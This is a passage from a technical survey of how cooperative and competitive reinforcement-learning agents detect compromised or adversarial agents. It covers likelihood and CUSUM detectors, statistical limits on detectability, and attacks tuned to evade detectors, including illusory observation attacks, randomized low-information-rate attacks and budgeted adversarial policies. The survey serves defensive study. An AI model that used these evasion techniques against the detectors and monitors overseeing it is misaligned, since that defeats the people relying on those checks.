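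Kazari and colleagues trained attackers at several settings of λ and compared the results at a fixed false-alarm rate. Attackers trained with a mild penalty were still detectable, and in the larger battle the detector caught one of them within 10 steps on average. Higher penalties made attacks harder to detect but also brought the compromised agent closer to its original policy, so the team recovered much of its performance.

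The exception was foraging, where an adaptive attacker did as much damage as the unrestrained one while the detector caught it in only about 20% of episodes. Kazari and colleagues offer two explanations. The agents may see too little of what their teammates see to predict them well, or the task may need such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it. For instance, if several agents must lift an item together, a teammate that arrives one step late can waste everyone's effort without doing anything very unlikely. Better predictors would help in the first case but not much in the second.

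A defender can check the first explanation before relying on such a detector. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) measures whether one agent's observations help predict a second agent's actions, beyond what can be predicted from the second agent's own history. It repeats the measurement after shuffling each agent's actions within an episode, because with limited data the estimate can be above zero even for unrelated agents.

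### What "undetectable in expectation" leaves out

The detector reacts to the actual score in each episode, not the expected score. Suppose the threshold is −1, normal play averages −0.4 and an all-out attack averages −3.4. An attacker that attacks in one randomly chosen game out of five has an expected score of exactly −1, so it counts as expectedly undetectable, yet the detector will catch it in nearly every game it attacks. Even an attacker that behaves the same way in every game will often cross the threshold by chance if its expected score is close to −1, and one crossing is enough for detection.

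The definition also excludes some attacks that the detector usually misses. An attacker that scores −0.8 in nine games out of ten and −5 in the tenth averages −1.22, so it violates the constraint, although the detector misses it nine times out of ten. A defender who cares about the chance of an alarm would have to limit that chance directly.

Within the definition, the relaxed problem gives the defender an upper bound on damage. It allows every attack that the original problem allows, so its best attack does at least as much damage as any expectedly undetectable one. However, only the best attack gives this bound, and training may not find it. A poorly trained attacker may do less damage than even the best attack under the original constraints. The convergence result that Kazari and colleagues rely on assumes that the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal attack for each value of λ, which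 deep reinforcement learning can't guarantee.

An exact analysis is possible in a simpler game, where one round's actions do not affect the next round's situation. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) studies such a game, in which players repeatedly follow recommendations from a shared source, such as a map server that suggests routes. An attacker corrupts the recommendations to hurt one player, who tries to detect the attack from its own payoffs. The paper derives the attacks with the best trade-off between damage and detectability, and a detector that is optimal against them in the limit where the penalty for false alarms becomes very large. According to the paper, no analytical solution exists for multi-agent reinforcement learning in general.

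### Continuous actions

A robot sets its motors to any value in a range, so its predictor has no short list of actions to choose from. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have the recurrent network predict a Gaussian distribution instead, with a mean m_t and a covariance matrix C_t that both change from step to step. The same score then becomes

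z_t = −½ (a_t − m_t)ᵀ C_t⁻¹ (a_t − m_t)

which is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the action and its predicted mean. If the prediction is right, the expected score of a normal agent with d action dimensions is always −d/2, with a variance of d/2, however much the prediction itself changes.

This constant mean makes it possible to use a *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) test:

S_t = max( 0, S_{t−1} + (−d/2 − z_t) / √(d/2) − k )

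The allowance k keeps small deviations from accumulating. A robot with four action dimensions has an expected score of −2. If k = 0.5, an action that scores −6 adds 2.33 to the sum, and an average action subtracts 0.5. A second sum tracks deviations in the opposite direction and detects scores that stay too close to 0, so an attacker can no longer avoid detection by always taking the most likely action.

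The tests used four tasks: Multiwalker, in which five two-legged robots carry a package; Tag, a chase; World Comm, a larger chase with places to hide; and Pistonball, in which ten pistons move a ball. The table compares an unrestrained attacker with two adaptive ones, which received a penalty whenever the score moved away from its normal mean. "Damage" is the loss of team reward as a share of the loss under the unrestrained attack.

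| Task | Unrestrained: AUC | Lower penalty: damage, AUC | Higher penalty: damage, AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiwalker | 0.996 | 89%, 0.929 | 81%, 0.954 |
| Tag | 0.993 | 99%, 0.988 | 88%, 0.968 |
| World Comm | 0.995 | 90%, 0.992 | 69%, 0.912 |
| Pistonball | 0.999 | 91%, 0.907 | 61%, 0.876 |

These are good results for the detector, since even the cautious attackers remained fairly easy to detect. But the experiments also contain evidence that these attackers were far from the worst case. In World Comm, an agent that took random actions cut the team's reward from 37.6 to 30.4, which is 66% of the unrestrained attacker's damage, and the detector's AUC was only 0.677. So random actions did almost as much damage as the more cautious adaptive attacker and were much harder to detect. In Multiwalker, doubling the penalty produced an attacker that did less damage and was also easier to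 detect.

Either training failed to find good evasive attacks, or the penalty was a poor way to train evasion. The second explanation seems at least partly true. The penalty applies to every deviation from the mean, in either direction, while the detector keeps running sums of signed deviations, in which small ones fade over time. An attacker that tracked these sums could do damage until one came near the threshold, then behave normally until that sum fell.

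Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can evade the detector, and they call the damage from random actions in World Comm negligible. This is hard to reconcile with the loss of about a fifth of the team's reward. In Multiwalker, a third type of attack, which shifted each action slightly in a harmful direction, did 32% of the unrestrained attacker's damage, and the detector's AUC against it was 0.674.

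The comparison with other detectors is more convincing. When each teammate looked only for unusual values in its own observations, the AUC in Multiwalker and Tag was between 0.50 and 0.61 for every attack. Predicting the compromised agent's actions raised it to more than 0.99 against the unrestrained attacker. Treating the dimensions of an action as independent lowered the AUC against random actions in Tag from 0.84 to 0.53. This supports the earlier worry about detectors that score each number in an observation separately.

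The Gaussian assumption is a weak point. Kazari and colleagues checked it by comparing the average score in normal play with its expected value, and the two matched closely in all four tasks (−2.010 against −2 in Multiwalker, for example). But the expected value is −d/2 for a distribution of any shape, as long as the predicted mean and covariance are correct, so the match does not show that the actions are Gaussian.

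Suppose a car always steers around an obstacle, going left (action −1) and right (action +1) equally often. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both normal actions score −0.5, but driving straight into the obstacle (action 0) scores 0, the best possible score. The second CUSUM might catch an agent that did this repeatedly, but the car would already have crashed the first time. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation can fail when the action distribution has several separate peaks.

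The number of predictors is a practical problem because 100 agents that all watch one another would need 9,900. Kazari and colleagues found that observers with similar viewpoints can share one predictor per watched agent with little effect on accuracy. For traffic lights that exchange messages, *BARD-MARL* (2026) instead combines a trust score with features of each agent's policy. It reached an AUC of 0.982 on a network of 100 agents when 10% of them were compromised.

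### Robots competing for territory

A *normalizing flow* can represent a distribution with several peaks. It is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation T from a simple distribution, such as a uniform one, to the distribution of real actions. The density of an action a in context s is

p(a | s) = p_u( T⁻¹(a | s) ) · |det J|

where p_u is the simple density and J is the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹, which accounts for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space.

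*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) uses such a network to watch groups of 3 to 20 robots that spread out to monitor an area. Each robot repeatedly moves toward the centre of the part of the area that is closer to it than to any other robot. Robots that do this tend to move away from one another, so an antagonist can take over a spot by heading for it.

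The network learned only from simulated normal robots. Wenger and colleagues tested it on five kinds of antagonist, four of which tried to hide to some degree. One behaved normally until it was almost in position and then crept toward its target. Another reported false positions until it arrived. The best detection rule averaged the log-probability of all of a robot's actions so far and caught at least 80% of each kind with fewer than 5% false alarms. Detection rates were slightly lower in 206 runs with real robots.

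A rule that counted unlikely actions missed most of the robots that reported false positions, because their only visible sign was a single impossible jump at the end. Unless the jump was small, its probability was low enough to pull the average below the threshold on its own.

Averaging has the opposite problem when an antagonist returns to normal behaviour. One antagonist set off the alarm early, then made enough normal moves to bring its average back above the threshold. Such misses were less serious because many of these robots had failed to take their target. When Wenger and colleagues excluded the unsuccessful ones, the detection rate for that kind of antagonist rose from 88.3% to 96.1%. A more troubling problem is that a robot that happened to start in a favourable position could keep control of its target while moving almost normally, which left little abnormal movement for any detector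 to find.

Once the group identifies an antagonist, it can ignore that robot's position and cover the area without it. The group can also tolerate some false alarms, since losing one normal robot does little harm. But with 19 normal robots and a false-alarm rate of 5% each, the group would exclude about one of them per run.

Human designers created these antagonists' disguises, and nobody trained the antagonists against the detector. The results therefore fall somewhere between those from attackers that ignore the detector and those from attackers that optimise against it.

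### Opponents that switch strategy

If an agent has several known strategies, an observer can run one predictor for each and check which fits best. In *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024) keep a running error for each known strategy. When the agent takes an action that a strategy gives probability p, that strategy's error rises by 1 − p and then falls by a correction. The correction is a weighted average of the error expected if the agent follows the strategy and the error expected if it acts at random.

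If a strategy gives one action a probability of 0.8 and each of four others 0.05, the expected error is 0.35 for an agent that follows the strategy and 0.8 for one that acts at random. Weighting the first value by 0.9 and the second by 0.1 gives a correction of 0.395. With this correction, the likely action lowers the running error by 0.195, and an unlikely one raises it by 0.555. When the running error of the currently assumed strategy reaches a limit, the observer assumes the strategy with the lowest error instead and switches to a response policy trained for it.

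Mridul and colleagues tested the method on two predators that had to catch two prey at the same time. One predator changed its target every 100 steps. The other averaged 90.0 points per episode with the method, compared with 60.1 for a standard agent without it, and its results varied much less.

In this method, the observer already has a good reply to every strategy in the bank, so it can respond to the other agent rather than only raise an alarm. An adversary trained against the observer would use a strategy that is not in the bank. All the running errors might then reach the limit together, which could itself serve as a novelty alarm, but the published method would pick one of the known strategies and play the wrong response. Mridul and colleagues leave unforeseen policies to future work.

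### Teammates and strangers

All of these detectors start from one or a few known normal policies. A team's designers have its policies and can record as many normal games as they like. An unfamiliar player in a competitive game has no agreed normal policy, so a failed prediction may only mean that the observer has never met this player.

Suppose a runner has trained with a blocker that steps left 90% of the time. A harmless new blocker that prefers to step right scores log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 for each step right, which is lower than the average that raised the alarm on the soldier above. The density model of the victim's activations had the same problem with sumo wrestlers, where competent but unfamiliar opponents looked as abnormal as random ones.

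A recurrent predictor trained with both kinds of blocker can do better than a fixed density model because it can infer which kind it is facing. At first it gives left and right equal probability, so either step scores 0. After three steps to the right, it should assign a 99.9% probability that this blocker prefers the right, and a sudden step to the left would score −2.19. Harmless players of either kind are then predictable, and a player who changes style partway through stands out.

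A third kind of blocker, which alternates between left and right, would still set off the alarm whether or not it was hostile. The predictor can separate familiar players from unfamiliar ones, but unfamiliarity isn't evidence of hostility in a game open to new players. Classifiers trained on known adversaries can detect hostility, but only in attacks similar to those in their training data.

Another option is to look for sudden changes within a game. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) does this to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an agent during training and later triggers. Because a policy can look different when other agents behave differently, even without an attack, it also measures how quickly the abnormality changes. Looking for sudden changes would not help against an adversary that plays the same way from the first step.

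The available responses also differ. A team can exclude a compromised member or override its actions, and *BehaviorGuard* allows intervention across the whole team in cooperative tasks. In competitive tasks it corrects only the victim, because the opponent's actions are not the defender's to correct. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) has the team learn to act well despite compromised members, without identifying them. The paper argues that a harmful action does its damage when the agent carries it out, and detecting it afterwards does not undo that. The method is for teams, but the argument applies equally to competitive tasks, where detecting an attack does not help a runner that has already fallen.

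Game theory offers a standard of normal play that does not depend on knowing the stranger's policy. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Betting on Equilibrium*, test whether the players' behaviour in a repeated game fits some equilibrium, without needing to know which one. For each player and each alternative action, the test in effect bets that the alternative would have paid more. It starts with a stake of 1 and after every round multiplies it by

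1 − λ · (actual payoff − payoff from the alternative)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the players are in equilibrium, none of these bets can be expected to make money. The test raises an alarm when any stake reaches the total number of actions, summed over the players, divided by the acceptable false-alarm rate. The chance of a false alarm then stays below that rate however long the game goes on, provided that the players draw their actions from the same distribution in every round.

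For example, in rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1 and a loss 0, suppose a badly trained victim always plays rock and an adversary always plays paper. With three actions for each of the two players and a 5% false-alarm rate, the alarm level is 6/0.05 = 120. The victim would have won every round with scissors, so with λ = 0.5 the bet on scissors grows by half each round and passes 120 after 12 rounds. No bet against the adversary ever grows, because paper is the best reply to rock.

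The test therefore detects a problem, but in the victim's play rather than the adversary's. A successful adversarial policy is close to a best response, so by this standard it plays well. A clumsy but harmless opponent, such as the limp blocker, could fail the test because it misses many chances to do better. A stake that kept growing against the runner's own policy would still be useful to the runner, since it would mean that the runner was being exploited or at least playing badly. But to compute it, the runner would have to know how each game would have gone if it had acted differently.

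## How much an attacker can change before a statistical test notices

Each detector described so far misses some attacks that another may easily catch. A statistical limit applies to all detectors, including those nobody has built. It depends only on how much attacked games differ from normal ones in the data the detector records.

### A ceiling on every detector

A *trajectory* τ is the complete, ordered record of a game. It has probability P₀(τ) in normal play and P₁(τ) under a particular attack. A detector divides the possible trajectories into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. Its false-alarm rate f is the total probability under P₀ of the trajectories that raise an alarm, and its detection rate d is their total probability under P₁.

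By the Neyman–Pearson theorem, the best possible detector is the *likelihood-ratio test*, which raises an alarm when

L(τ) = log( P₁(τ) / P₀(τ) )

passes a threshold. The *total variation distance* limits how well even this test can do:

TV = ½ · Σ_τ | P₁(τ) − P₀(τ) |

The total variation distance (TV) between a detector's inputs with and without an attack equals the largest difference any detector can achieve between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. If TV is 0.1, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 11% of attacks, and no detector has an AUC above 0.595.

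TV is hard to calculate for long games because it does not split into steps. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* does:

KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) = Σ_τ P₁(τ) · log( P₁(τ) / P₀(τ) )

This is the average of L(τ) over attacked games, measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The divergence of a whole game is the sum of the average divergences of its steps, each calculated given what came before. *Pinsker's inequality* links the two measures:

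TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

A game with a total divergence of 0.02 nats therefore has a TV of at most 0.1. Above 2 nats the inequality gives no useful bound, since TV can't exceed 1.

KL depends on the order of its arguments. Suppose an attack leaves nine games in ten unchanged and in the tenth shows the victim something that never happens in normal play. KL(P₁ ‖ P₀) is then infinite, but KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) is only 0.105. If the attack instead avoids something that normally happens in a tenth of games, the two values swap. TV is 0.1 in both cases. Pinsker's inequality holds for either order, so an attacker who keeps either KL value small is hard to detect.

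### Evidence adds up

Suppose an attack produces 0.05 nats of divergence per step. Shifting a single Gaussian measurement, such as the angle of the blocker's knee, by about a third of its standard deviation could do this. A single step is weak evidence of an attack, because the total variation distance is at most 0.16. But the ideal test adds up the log-likelihood ratio over all steps, and under attack this total rises by an average of 0.05 per step.

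In normal play, the likelihood ratio has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching 1,000. A threshold of ln 1000 = 6.91 on the running total therefore keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 0.001. The ideal test takes roughly 6.91 / 0.05 ≈ 138 steps on average to reach it, but this varies a lot between games, with a standard deviation of about 74 steps in the knee example.

This calculation assumes the defender knows when the attack would begin, which is reasonable for an opponent that is adversarial from the first step. If a normal agent might be hijacked at any moment, the defender needs a CUSUM test with a higher threshold. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) gives a formula for this threshold. For a false-alarm probability of 0.001 over 300 steps, it is ln(2 · 300 / 0.001) = 13.3, which takes about 266 steps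 to reach.

A short attack may end before a test can reliably detect it. If the runner falls after 40 steps, the total divergence is only 2 nats. In the knee example, the best test with a false-alarm probability of 0.001 would have caught about 14% of these attacks by that point. An attacker that needs only one decisive moment can also play normally until that moment, so a detector has no evidence before it.

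Hiding for a long time is much harder. To be sure of keeping the total variation distance below 0.1 over 300 steps, the attacker must keep the total KL divergence within 0.02 nats. Spread evenly, this allows a shift of about 1% of a standard deviation at each step. Evidence also accumulates over repeated games against the same opponent, although the victim may lose many games before the test detects the attack.

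Real detectors do worse than the ideal test because the defender knows neither P₀ nor P₁. Suppose the defender tests for a shift in the left knee, but the attacker shifts the right knee, whose angle varies independently. The running total then falls by an average of 0.05 per step, exactly as in normal play, and the attack goes unnoticed. The defender can test for many possible attacks and use whichever fits best, but a good fit is then more likely to occur by chance, so the threshold has to rise. The model of normal play is also imperfect. If its errors are as large as the attack's effect, evidence of an attack can build up just as quickly in harmless games.

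### Trading damage for time

Russo and Proutiere studied an attacker that sits between the victim and the system it controls, and replaces the victim's actions. Earlier work tried to make such attacks stealthy by limiting the distance between the original action and its replacement. Russo and Proutiere object that this ignores the system's dynamics. A small change of action may lead to a state the system does not normally reach, while the effect of a larger one may be hard to distinguish from noise.

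They instead limit the *information rate*, the average evidence per step available to the ideal test:

I = E[ KL( P_attack(· | s, b) ‖ P(· | s, b) ) ]

Here b is the action the victim intended, P gives the normal probabilities of the next state, and the average is over the states that occur under attack. An attack is ε-stealthy if I is at most ε.

The best stealthy attacks are generally randomized. Suppose the victim's intended action leads to a good state 80% of the time and the attacker's replacement does so only 20% of the time. Replacing every action produces 0.83 nats of evidence per step, so the ideal test reaches its threshold of 6.91 after about eight steps, all with bad actions. Replacing one action in four, chosen at random, produces only 0.061 nats per step. The test then takes about 113 steps, during which the attacker replaces about 28 actions. If the game lasts long enough,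 replacing fewer actions per step therefore does more than three times as much damage before detection.

Russo and Proutiere tested this trade-off on a stock-control problem with uncertain demand. Among attacks that reduced the victim's reward by similar amounts, the one optimised for a low information rate took about three times as long to detect as the one limited by distance. An attack restricted to deterministic replacements had little room to trade damage for stealth. As its penalty for detectability rose, its information rate stayed near 0.56 nats and then dropped to zero.

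A defender can also work in reverse, fixing an amount of damage and computing the lowest information rate at which an attacker could cause it. The defender can then compare policies by how detectable a harmful attack on each would have to be. Russo and Proutiere minimise an upper bound on the rate to make the problem solvable, so the true minimum may be lower.

### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, apply the same idea to observation attacks. An *ε-illusory attack* minimises the victim's reward subject to

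KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) ≤ ε

where a trajectory contains everything the victim observes and does. The limit applies to the whole trajectory, so an attack cannot pass by making each observation plausible on its own if the sequence makes no sense.

An attack is *perfectly illusory* if it changes what the victim observes but has a divergence of zero. In the paper's example, a system starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker that always reports the wrong state can be detected, because the victim then observes A two thirds of the time instead of one third. The perfect attack always reports B when the state is A, but reports A only half the time when the state is B. The victim still observes A one third of the time, but it is wrong about the state two thirds of the time. With the paper's payoffs, its expected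 reward falls from 1 to 1/6.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect attacks without any training. The attacker shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting position, which is just as likely as the original because the distribution of starting positions is symmetric. It then shows the victim a simulation that responds correctly to the victim's actions. In a pole-balancing task, for example, the victim balances a simulated pole while the real one falls over. This works only if the attacker controls every observation and has an accurate simulator, and if the victim cannot see its true reward.

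They trained the other illusory attacks by *dual ascent*. Training adjusts the weight of a penalty to keep the attacker within its limit, as with the adaptive attackers of Kazari and colleagues, but here the limit is on the divergence. The divergence of whole trajectories is hard to estimate, so in practice they used the squared distance between each observation shown to the victim and the one the true dynamics would predict from the previous observation shown.

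The victims used PEDM, the detector based on predicting the next state, with a CUSUM rule set to flag 3% of normal episodes. The conventional and ε-illusory attacks had the same limit on the size of each change, and the perfect attack had a much looser one. The conventional attack learned to do as much damage as possible within its limit. Each cell in the table gives the victim's reward and the share of episodes flagged.

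| Task | No attack | Conventional | ε-illusory | Perfect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −189, 3.2% | −1387, 100% | −980, 3.6% | −1205, 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500, 3.2% | 9, 100% | 11, 3.7% | 30, 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2595, 3.1% | −1644, 100% | −241, 0% | 6, 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958, 2.8% | −761, 95.6% | −261, 1.6% | 679, 3.1% |

The ε-illusory attacks did severe damage in all four tasks, and the PEDM detector flagged them about as often as normal play, or less. But the test favoured the attacks, because their training penalised errors in predicting the next observation, which is nearly what PEDM measures, and because Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to the detector's sensitivity in each task. A detector such as DEXTER, which checks for patterns over several steps, might have caught more of them.

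The HalfCheetah result also shows that this attack was detectable in principle. An attack indistinguishable from normal play should have raised about 31 alarms in 1,000 episodes, but this one raised none. The attack's observations were apparently more predictable than real ones, so a detector that also flagged unusually low scores might have caught it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also showed ten graduate-level students short videos of two of the tasks and asked whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. The students said that 34% of the unattacked videos showed a different system, compared with 32% under an ε-illusory attack and 81% under the conventional attack. This suggests that the illusory attacks look natural, but it is weak evidence that people can't detect them, because there were few participants and the CartPole videos lasted only ten frames, which left little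 time for evidence to accumulate.

### What an opponent can hide

The mathematics of testing applies to adversarial policies without change. P₀ describes games against an ordinary opponent and P₁ games against the adversary. The victim's frozen policy and the physics are the same in both, so they cancel in the likelihood ratio. For a detector that observes the full state and the opponent's actions,

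L = Σ_t log( μ′(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t) )

where μ is the ordinary opponent's policy and μ′ the adversary's. A detector that cannot observe the actions has to compare the victim-experienced dynamics instead, which can never provide more evidence and usually provides less.

Most of Russo and Proutiere's analysis also applies to adversarial opponents. Their attacker changes the probabilities of the victim's actions, while an adversarial opponent changes the probabilities of its own, but both change how likely each next state is. Random, partial deviations should therefore help an opponent as they help the attacker.

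The perfect illusion does not carry over. An opponent cannot show the runner a blocker that is not there, and it cannot hide the result of the game. Suppose the detector's record includes who won. "The opponent won" is then an event that a detector could use as its alarm, so

adversary's win rate − ordinary opponent's win rate ≤ TV

The adversarial blocker that Gleave and colleagues trained won 86% of its games, and the ordinary blocker won 47%, so the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of games they produced was at least 0.39. An ideal test that used only the results would need about 21 games to reach a false-alarm probability of 0.001. The victim of an illusory attack doesn't get even this evidence, because its observations indicate that it is doing well.

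This inequality guarantees only that a successful adversary changes what the victim observes by the end of the game. The change may come too late to prevent the loss, and a better opponent that plays in an ordinary way would cause one too. If the victim cannot observe the result, an opponent might do harm without changing anything the victim observes.

An opponent has an advantage over an attacker that edits observations, because the states it brings about are real. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a state *valid* if some policy can reach it, and an observation *history-aligned* if it could follow from what the victim has recently observed. The paper's attack uses an image generator to approximate both properties, for example when it removes pedestrians from a car's camera view. The states an opponent brings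 about are automatically valid and physically continuous with earlier ones. However, the opponent can reach only states that its own legal actions lead to.

### Must a harmful state be a rare one?

Harmful states are likely to be rare, because a victim that often met such a state in training would often have lost there, and training would have corrected its behaviour.

Suppose that ordinary blockers lie down in one game in 1,000, and that the runner loses 90% of those games and 50% of the others. Fixing this weakness completely would win the runner less than one extra game in 1,000, so training provides little incentive to fix it. An adversary that always lies down wins 90% of its games, but the ideal test gains 6.91 nats of evidence as soon as the blocker is on the ground, enough for an alarm at the 0.001 level. If the adversary lies down in only one game in 100, the test needs about 490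 games, but the adversary's win rate is then only 0.36 percentage points higher than an ordinary blocker's, so in this example the attacker can't do much harm without being conspicuous.

Now suppose the runner passes on the left or the right equally often and leans slightly beforehand toward the side it will take. Ordinary blockers ignore the lean and pick a side at random, so they stop the runner half the time. Nothing in training penalized the lean. An adversary that has learned to read it picks the correct side and wins every time.

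None of the resulting states is rare in normal play, where each combination of the runner's side and the blocker's side occurs 25% of the time. The adversary produces two of these combinations, each half the time. A density model fitted to normal play gives all four the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. The blocker still steps left as often as right. The action score that Kazari and colleagues used also stays at its maximum of zero, because a predictor trained on ordinary blockers assigns both steps equal probability.

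The ideal test gains ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence from each attempt and reaches the threshold after ten attempts. Its only evidence is that the blocker keeps guessing correctly, and the runner loses each time the blocker does, so no detector could warn the runner before its first loss.

A harmful state need not be rare, although an opponent that wins more often must change how frequently some outcomes occur. The real runner probably has weaknesses in both rare and common states. Gleave and colleagues found an adversary that relied on contorted postures, but ordinary blockers already won 47% of games, so the runner must often have been in losing positions during normal play. An attacker could try to put it in those positions more often. The later blocker that won about 84% of games by moving into the runner's path may have done something like this.

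### How researchers measure stealth

Most studies of perturbation attacks use much weaker standards than a limit on trajectory divergence. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make small changes to the images seen by game-playing agents, taking account of earlier changes. They limited the overall size of each change, measured how similar the altered images looked to the originals, and ran two existing detectors on 1,000 altered images per attack. In Pong, the detectors flagged 45% and 35% of the images altered by the new attack, compared with 83% and 77% for a simple older attack. The researchers conclude that their attack can effectively evade detection.

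Those figures can be used to compare attacks, but they don't show that any attack evades detection. He and colleagues report no false-alarm rates, and a detector that flags 45% of attacked images is useless if it also flags 45% of normal ones, but excellent if it flags only 1% of them. The rates also apply to single images. Even if the first detector flagged 30% of normal images, its alarms would provide about 0.05 nats of evidence per image. If the images were independent, about 140 would be enough for a test with a false-alarm probability of 0.001. Successive game frames are not independent, so a real test would need more, but an agent playing Pong receives a great many frames.

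A test that compares whole sets of observations can miss implausible changes between consecutive ones. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies attacks on an agent that controls a building's energy storage. It compares all the observations from an attacked episode with the originals, ignoring their order. It also examines changes from one observation to the next, because a temperature can be plausible on its own but impossible ten minutes after the previous reading. The most damaging attack raised a normalised measure of electricity consumption from 0.88 to 3.27, but it altered temperature readings by several degrees at every observation, which would be obvious to anyone who looked.

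The word "illusory" is also now used more loosely. *CIVA* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that plan from images, implements the illusory attack by penalizing the distance between each altered image and a single predicted clean image. An attack could keep this distance small at every step and still shift the distribution of whole trajectories, for example by always moving a ball slightly to the left.

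Results against a fixed detector can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, reported a detector that caught all known perturbation attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents, but this result could not cover attacks that may later be trained to evade it. A better test is to freeze the detector and train new attackers against it. When *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) did this with four behaviour detectors, the highest miss rate the new attackers achieved was 23% against the best detector and 81% against one trained only on a fixed set of behaviour.

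## Training an opponent to stay close to normal play

An attacker who wants to hide can limit how far the opponent departs from its normal policy, instead of penalising a particular detector's score. In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) do this by giving the attacker control of the opponent only part of the time. They do so because a hijacker may meet resistance and gain only partial control, and because the adversaries that Gleave and colleagues trained behave so strangely that a still image can give them away.

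### Sharing control with the normal policy

At each step, the opponent follows its normal policy μ with probability 1 − ε and the attacker's policy φ with probability ε. The victim therefore faces the mixture

μ_ε(a | s) = (1 − ε) · μ(a | s) + ε · φ(a | s)

The attacker chooses φ to minimise the victim's expected discounted reward,

V(π, μ_ε) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r_t ]

where π is the victim's frozen policy and each reward r_t lies between 0 and 1. The probability ε is the *attack budget*. With ε = 0 there is no attack. With ε = 1 the attacker has full control, as in the original robot experiments. If a blocker normally steps left half the time and the attacker always wants it to step left, a budget of 0.2 produces a blocker that steps left 60% of the time.

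The attacker can treat the random switching as part of the environment, so it still has a one-player learning problem and can train with PPO. The mixture comes from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), where the adversary sometimes takes over the agent's own controls. Liu and colleagues apply the mixture to a different agent in the same game.

A fixed probability is a natural model of a hijacker with unreliable access. It fits less well when an attacker has full control and holds back to hide, because that attacker could save its deviations for the moments when they do the most harm.

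### Three bounds

Liu and colleagues prove three limits on what a budget of ε can change:

- Victim's value: |V(π, μ) − V(π, μ_ε)| ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²
- State distribution: Σ_s |d(s) − d_ε(s)| ≤ 2γε / (1 − γ)
- Victim-experienced dynamics: D( T_{μ_ε}(· | s, b) ‖ T_μ(· | s, b) ) ≤ D( μ_ε(· | s) ‖ μ(· | s) )

In the second bound, d is the state distribution without the attack and d_ε is the state distribution with it. Both give less weight to later steps. The sum is twice the total variation distance, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no states in common. In the third bound, D can be the total variation distance, the KL divergence or any other measure in the same family.

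The first two bounds grow with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, because one deviation can change every state that follows. Liu and colleagues do not state their discount factor, but 0.99 is a common choice, and their main comparison uses a budget of ε = 0.2. With these values, the second bound is 2 × 0.99 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 39.6, which guarantees nothing because the distance cannot exceed 2. Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires ε of about 0.0005, or one deviation in 2,000 steps.

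The value bound is equally loose. It allows a loss of 4,000, but a victim that earns at most 1 per step can lose at most 100. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may not be tight when γ is close to 1.

A better proof does not help much. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) compares two policies by running them with the same random numbers, so the two games are identical until the policies first choose different actions. Here, the attacked game matches the normal one until the attacker first gains control, which happens within t steps with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Averaging this probability over the discounted steps gives a state shift of at most 2γε / (1 − γ(1 − ε)), and the same reasoning limits the loss of value. The table compares both pairs of bounds at γ = 0.99.

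| Budget ε | Value loss (at most 100): published bound | Sharper bound | State shift (at most 2): published bound | Sharper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 96 | 39.6 | 1.90 |
| 0.005 | 100 | 33 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.0005 | 10 | 4.8 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

A budget of 0.0005 guarantees that the state distribution stays close to normal, but the attacker can do little. It never gains control in 86% of 300-step games, so it cannot raise its win rate by more than 14 percentage points. Liu and colleagues tested a budget 400 times larger.

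The third bound is more informative for a single step. A mixture with budget ε differs from the normal policy by a total variation distance of at most ε. The same limit applies to the distribution of the victim's next state, because the physics can reduce the difference between two opponents but cannot increase it. Liu and colleagues conclude that a small budget assures low detectability as Russo and Proutiere and Franzmeyer and colleagues use the term. But those two teams limit the evidence accumulated over time. With ε = 0.2, the KL divergence of normal play from the attack can reach 0.22 nats per step, or 67 nats over 300 steps, which is far too much to guarantee stealth. The KL divergence of the attack from normal play can be infinite, because the attacker may do something that the normal policy never does.

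*Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025) studies an attacker who replaces a controller's actions according to a fixed rule. If the rule changes the transition probabilities at all, the controller eventually detects the attack with probability 1. To stay hidden forever, the attacker must keep those probabilities exactly the same, which is possible when different mixtures of actions lead to the same next states.

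### The same budget with different effects

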